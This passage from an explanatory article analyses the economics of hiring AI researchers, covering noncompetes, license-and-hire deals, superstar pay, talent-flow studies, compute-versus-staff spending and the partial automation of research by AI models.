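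Many of the people who left probably had more than one motive. DeepMind's staff were also tired. One engineer described having long worked 60-hour weeks to catch up with rivals, and the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates. Higher pay elsewhere is harder to resist for someone who is exhausted and doubts that their employer will win.

### Noncompetes and trade secrets

Most of these researchers can move between labs such as Google and OpenAI within days because so many of the labs are in California. State law there voids almost every noncompete, a contract term that bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time.

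Employers in California can still sue over trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. Such suits can protect designs and documents, but they do much less to protect tacit knowledge, because the law generally lets people take their skill and judgement to a new employer.

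British courts, by contrast, will enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. London-based DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompetes of six to 12 months and pays their normal salaries while they wait (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Much of what a researcher knows about a lab's current models will be out of date after a year, so the clauses protect secrets better than they keep staff. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel all worked in London, and Anthropic still hired them, though their contract terms are not public.

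### License-and-hire deals

A large company can also hire most of a startup's best people at once. In a license-and-hire deal, it pays to license the startup's technology and recruits the founders and key staff without buying the company. In 2024, Microsoft paid Inflection, a chatbot maker, $620 million for a license and $30 million for a promise not to sue, and hired nearly the whole team. Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI brought back Shazeer, who had left Google to co-found the startup. In 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hire its core team.

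As with Meta's investment in Scale AI, the price of such a deal does not measure the recruits' pay. The deal also does not bind them for long. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years after Google's payment.

The deals can be much worse for employees who stay behind. The license fee goes to the startup, which typically has to pay its creditors and preferred investors before ordinary shareholders. Inflection's early investors recovered 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, while ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing, according to an analysis by the venture firm Founder Collective. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Anyone choosing between a startup's stock and a salary from Google has to consider that the startup's founders may leave in this way.

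Competition authorities have been slow to act on license-and-hire deals, partly because the deals do not look like ordinary takeovers. American law requires companies to notify the government of large mergers before completing them, but none of the main deals went through that process. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and ruled in 2024 that hiring a team and licensing its technology could amount to a merger. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition.

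In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission announced a review of such arrangements in January 2026, and three senators called them de facto mergers in a letter the next month. The Department of Justice began investigating the largest one, in which the chipmaker Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. Neither agency had reached a conclusion by 7 November. After the Groq deal, Nvidia also hired the team behind the startup Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, another co-author of the transformer paper, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

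## Does scarce talent give the largest labs an advantage of scale?

The claim that scarce talent favours the largest labs may mean that a researcher produces more at a larger lab, that a larger lab can pay more, or that strong staff attract more strong staff. Only the first is strictly an economy of scale, an advantage in cost or output per unit that grows with the size of the firm. The money for high pay can come from other businesses, as Meta's advertising profits could in 2025, when its models lagged behind. Strong staff attracting more strong staff is a form of cumulative advantage, and it could help a small lab with an excellent team as much as a large one.

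### What one idea is worth

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn vastly more than others who are nearly as good. Audiences do not accept several mediocre performances in place of one outstanding one, and a performer needs little extra effort to reach a larger audience. A singer records a song once, whether ten thousand people buy it or ten million. The best performers can therefore serve much of the market, so small differences in talent produce large differences in income.

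In AI research, a lab's compute takes the place of the audience. A better way to train or run a model takes about the same effort to invent whether the lab uses it on a thousand chips or a million. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If a researcher who costs $10 million a year found a way to do the same work for 1% less, Anthropic would save about $89 million in six months and recover the researcher's annual cost in about three weeks. A lab that spends $50 million over the same period would save only $0.5 million, less than the $5 million the researcher costs in that time.

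The example assumes that the idea applies to all the spending, including the chips that serve customers, and that nobody else would have found it. Many ideas help only with training, or only with one kind of model. If a colleague would have found the same improvement three months later, the researcher's contribution was worth about $45 million rather than $89 million. Large labs have more such colleagues, so the example overstates their advantage, but the error would have to be enormous to account for the whole 179-to-1 gap.

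The value of a good idea has also grown much faster than the number of employees. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An idea that cut this spending by 1% would have saved about $4 million in 2023 and would save almost $400 million a year at the latest rate, about 90 times as much. Anthropic's headcount grew about 18-fold between late 2023 and September 2026.

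These sums are the most that a lab should be willing to pay, but what it does pay depends on the next-highest bidder. If only one lab had billions of dollars' worth of compute, it could hire almost anyone by slightly beating the small labs' offers. But several labs now operate on that scale, and they bid against each other until much of the gain goes to the researcher. Their scale therefore gives them an advantage over small labs but not over each other.

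### Talent as a barrier to entry

Vipra and Korinek argue that scarce talent keeps new companies out of the market. They say an entrant has to hire at least some of its staff from the leading companies, and they assume these people will seldom join a lagging company without a large raise. They expect fiercer competition behind the frontier because many more engineers can do the work there.

The assumption about raises has held up only partly, since some researchers have left Google for young labs whose stock might multiply in value. A large research staff also doesn't guarantee success. Vipra and Korinek cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which Google, including DeepMind, contributed more papers than any other organisation to NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, in 2019. Google's researchers had also invented the transformer, but OpenAI was the first to turn transformer models into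 a commercial success.

### Do firms that have hired more attract more?

The most detailed test of cumulative advantage covers AI jobs in general. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They studied the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia separately and excluded moves between them. They counted a move as AI-related if the title or description of the job the person left contained any of 213 terms, such as "deep learning" or "chatbot".

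Among companies that hired at least one person from an AI job in a given year, the top tenth made 55.8% of those hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other jobs, the top tenth's share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was moving toward the concentration that is normal elsewhere. Some of the rise probably comes from the growth of a tiny market. In 2010, only eight companies in the Southeast Asian data hired anyone from an AI job, and all eight hired the same number.

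Li and colleagues then estimated how strongly past hiring predicts new hiring. In their model, a company's rate of new hiring is proportional to its number of past hires raised to a power, the attachment exponent. If one company has made 1,000 hires and another 100, an exponent of 1 means the larger company makes ten times as many new hires, so its lead stays at ten to one. The American estimate for AI work is 1.046, which means the larger company makes about 11.1 times as many new hires and its lead slowly widens. The lead slowly narrows at the estimate for other work, 0.965, because the larger company then makes only about 9.2 times as many.

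| Market | Exponent, AI work | Exponent, other work | Central firms that keep their place each year, AI work | Same, other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.046 | 0.965 | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 1.035 | 0.960 | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 1.239 | 0.972 | 32.0% | 79.8% |

The American and European effects are small, and they may not come from past hires, because Li and colleagues did not separately estimate each company's appeal. A company that pays well year after year will have many past hires and many new ones, even if recruits do not care who already works there.

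The leading companies also changed often. Li and colleagues defined central firms as the top tenth by PageRank, a score that rises with the number of people a company hires, with hires from other central companies counting more. Each year, more than a quarter of the central US firms in AI dropped out of the top tenth, compared with less than a tenth in other work. A small group of companies can therefore take a growing share of recruits even as its membership changes.

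Li and colleagues found that companies that climbed sharply in this ranking were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that had not, but they found no clear gain in earnings. The climb may not have caused the higher valuations, since good prospects could have attracted both the recruits and the investors.

The results are weak evidence about frontier labs. The data omit OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private, and the ten most central American firms in 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. Anthropic's recent success in hiring from much larger companies suggests that an employer's size is not decisive in hiring for frontier AI.

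### What works against the largest labs

Employees who leave for a competitor take their knowledge of the lab's methods with them. Zhou Chang, a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, left in 2024 and joined ByteDance, and Chinese media reported that Alibaba took him to arbitration over his noncompete agreement. Alibaba evidently thought his knowledge was worth protecting, but outsiders cannot tell which methods, if any, ByteDance gained from him.

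Such moves narrow the knowledge gap between labs, but a lab with more compute still gains more from the same idea. A method that leaks from Anthropic to the lab spending $50 million still saves that lab only $0.5 million. Most of the benefit from leaks goes to other large labs.

Well-known researchers can also raise money for their own labs, as David Silver did when he raised $1.1 billion. That is enough to hire an excellent team and run many experiments. But Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about ten days, so a founder who wants to compete at the frontier has to keep raising sums that few investors can supply.

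Large teams are harder to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950. Researchers in a big team are also more likely to duplicate each other's work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) allows for such losses by raising a lab's total research effort to a power of at most 1.

They do not estimate this power, but suppose it is 0.5. A lab with ten times the staff and research compute would then find improvements only about 3.2 times as fast. If each improvement also applies to ten times as much spending, the lab saves about 32 times as much in total, for ten times the cost. In this simple calculation, coordination losses shrink the advantage of scale but cancel it only if the extra staff find nothing new. The calculation assumes that the lab has enough customers to use all that compute and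 that good ideas do not run out.

Rival labs can also catch up quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, at six to 12 months. High pay for researchers makes less sense if their work keeps a lab ahead for only a few months. But PitchBook argues that business customers do not switch suppliers easily, so a short technical lead can win revenue that outlasts it. Customers who have built their software around one model have good reason to stay, but this protects the company that signed them up first, which may not have the best researchers.

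### Does compute matter more than staff?

Frontier labs spend much more on compute than on people. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.80 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of personnel expenses. In the third quarter it spent about $5.80, based on compute and infrastructure costs of $9.863 billion reported by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Some of the increase came from higher prices, since Anthropic had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

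Compute also costs more than staff at smaller labs. In Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending, as summarized in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), compute took between 57% and 70% of the total at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, so its compute share is a poor guide to research spending. But at Z.ai, compute for research and development alone took 58% of all spending.

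A bigger bill does not make compute more important, because a lab with chips and no researchers would discover nothing. What matters more is how easily a lab can replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek with data from 2014 to 2024. Their first model fits the equation

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is roughly the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Above 1, the two are good substitutes. Near 0, the lab needs them in fixed proportions.

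In Whitfill and Wu's first model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. At that elasticity, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee if wages double relative to the price of compute. But researchers need to test ideas on AI models close to the size of the best ones, and those keep growing. The second model therefore replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. With that change, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that doubling the staff without running more experiments does not speed up progress.

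The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the data contain only 27 observations, one per lab per year, and the headcounts include product and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most labs, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it fixes the number of experiments in advance.

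If staff and experiments have to be combined in fixed proportions, a small lab with a brilliant team but little compute gets little done, which would explain why Google could win over Geoffrey Hinton by offering to run larger models. If they are good substitutes, a small lab can partly make up for having fewer chips by designing experiments more carefully, but a rich lab can also respond to high pay demands by buying more chips and hiring fewer people.

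### What happens when AI does the research?

AI models already do some of this work. PitchBook reports that Anthropic merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. The company is also counting on AI for discoveries, which these figures don't measure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns in its filing that it will lose to competitors if this fails.

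Automating part of research can make the remaining people more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI becomes able to do 90 days' worth of it almost instantly. The project still takes ten days of human work, and each researcher can finish ten times as many projects. A lab would pay more for someone who does those ten days well. As AI improves, however, the human share shrinks, and the premium disappears once no task requires a person.

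For now, much of the work left to people seems to be judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do and graded the results by the standards for human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

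Newer models had similar weaknesses in November. None of the six in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met Epoch AI's standard for employees. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design and differ from frontier model training, but experienced lab researchers also have to choose experiments and notice faulty ones. Hugging Face's engineers needed that kind of judgement to find the fault in a training run that looked healthy.

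This suggests that engineers who carry out well-specified work will lose bargaining power before the researchers who decide what to try. The researchers' advantage may be brief. In the November tests, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Claude Fable 5.2's predecessor had scored only 65% a month earlier.

Even AI with excellent judgement would need compute for its experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, along with training compute and data. Running the AI researchers would also take compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI workers equals the effective compute available to run them divided by the compute each one needs, so a lab with ten times the compute could run ten times as many equally good AI researchers without hiring anyone.
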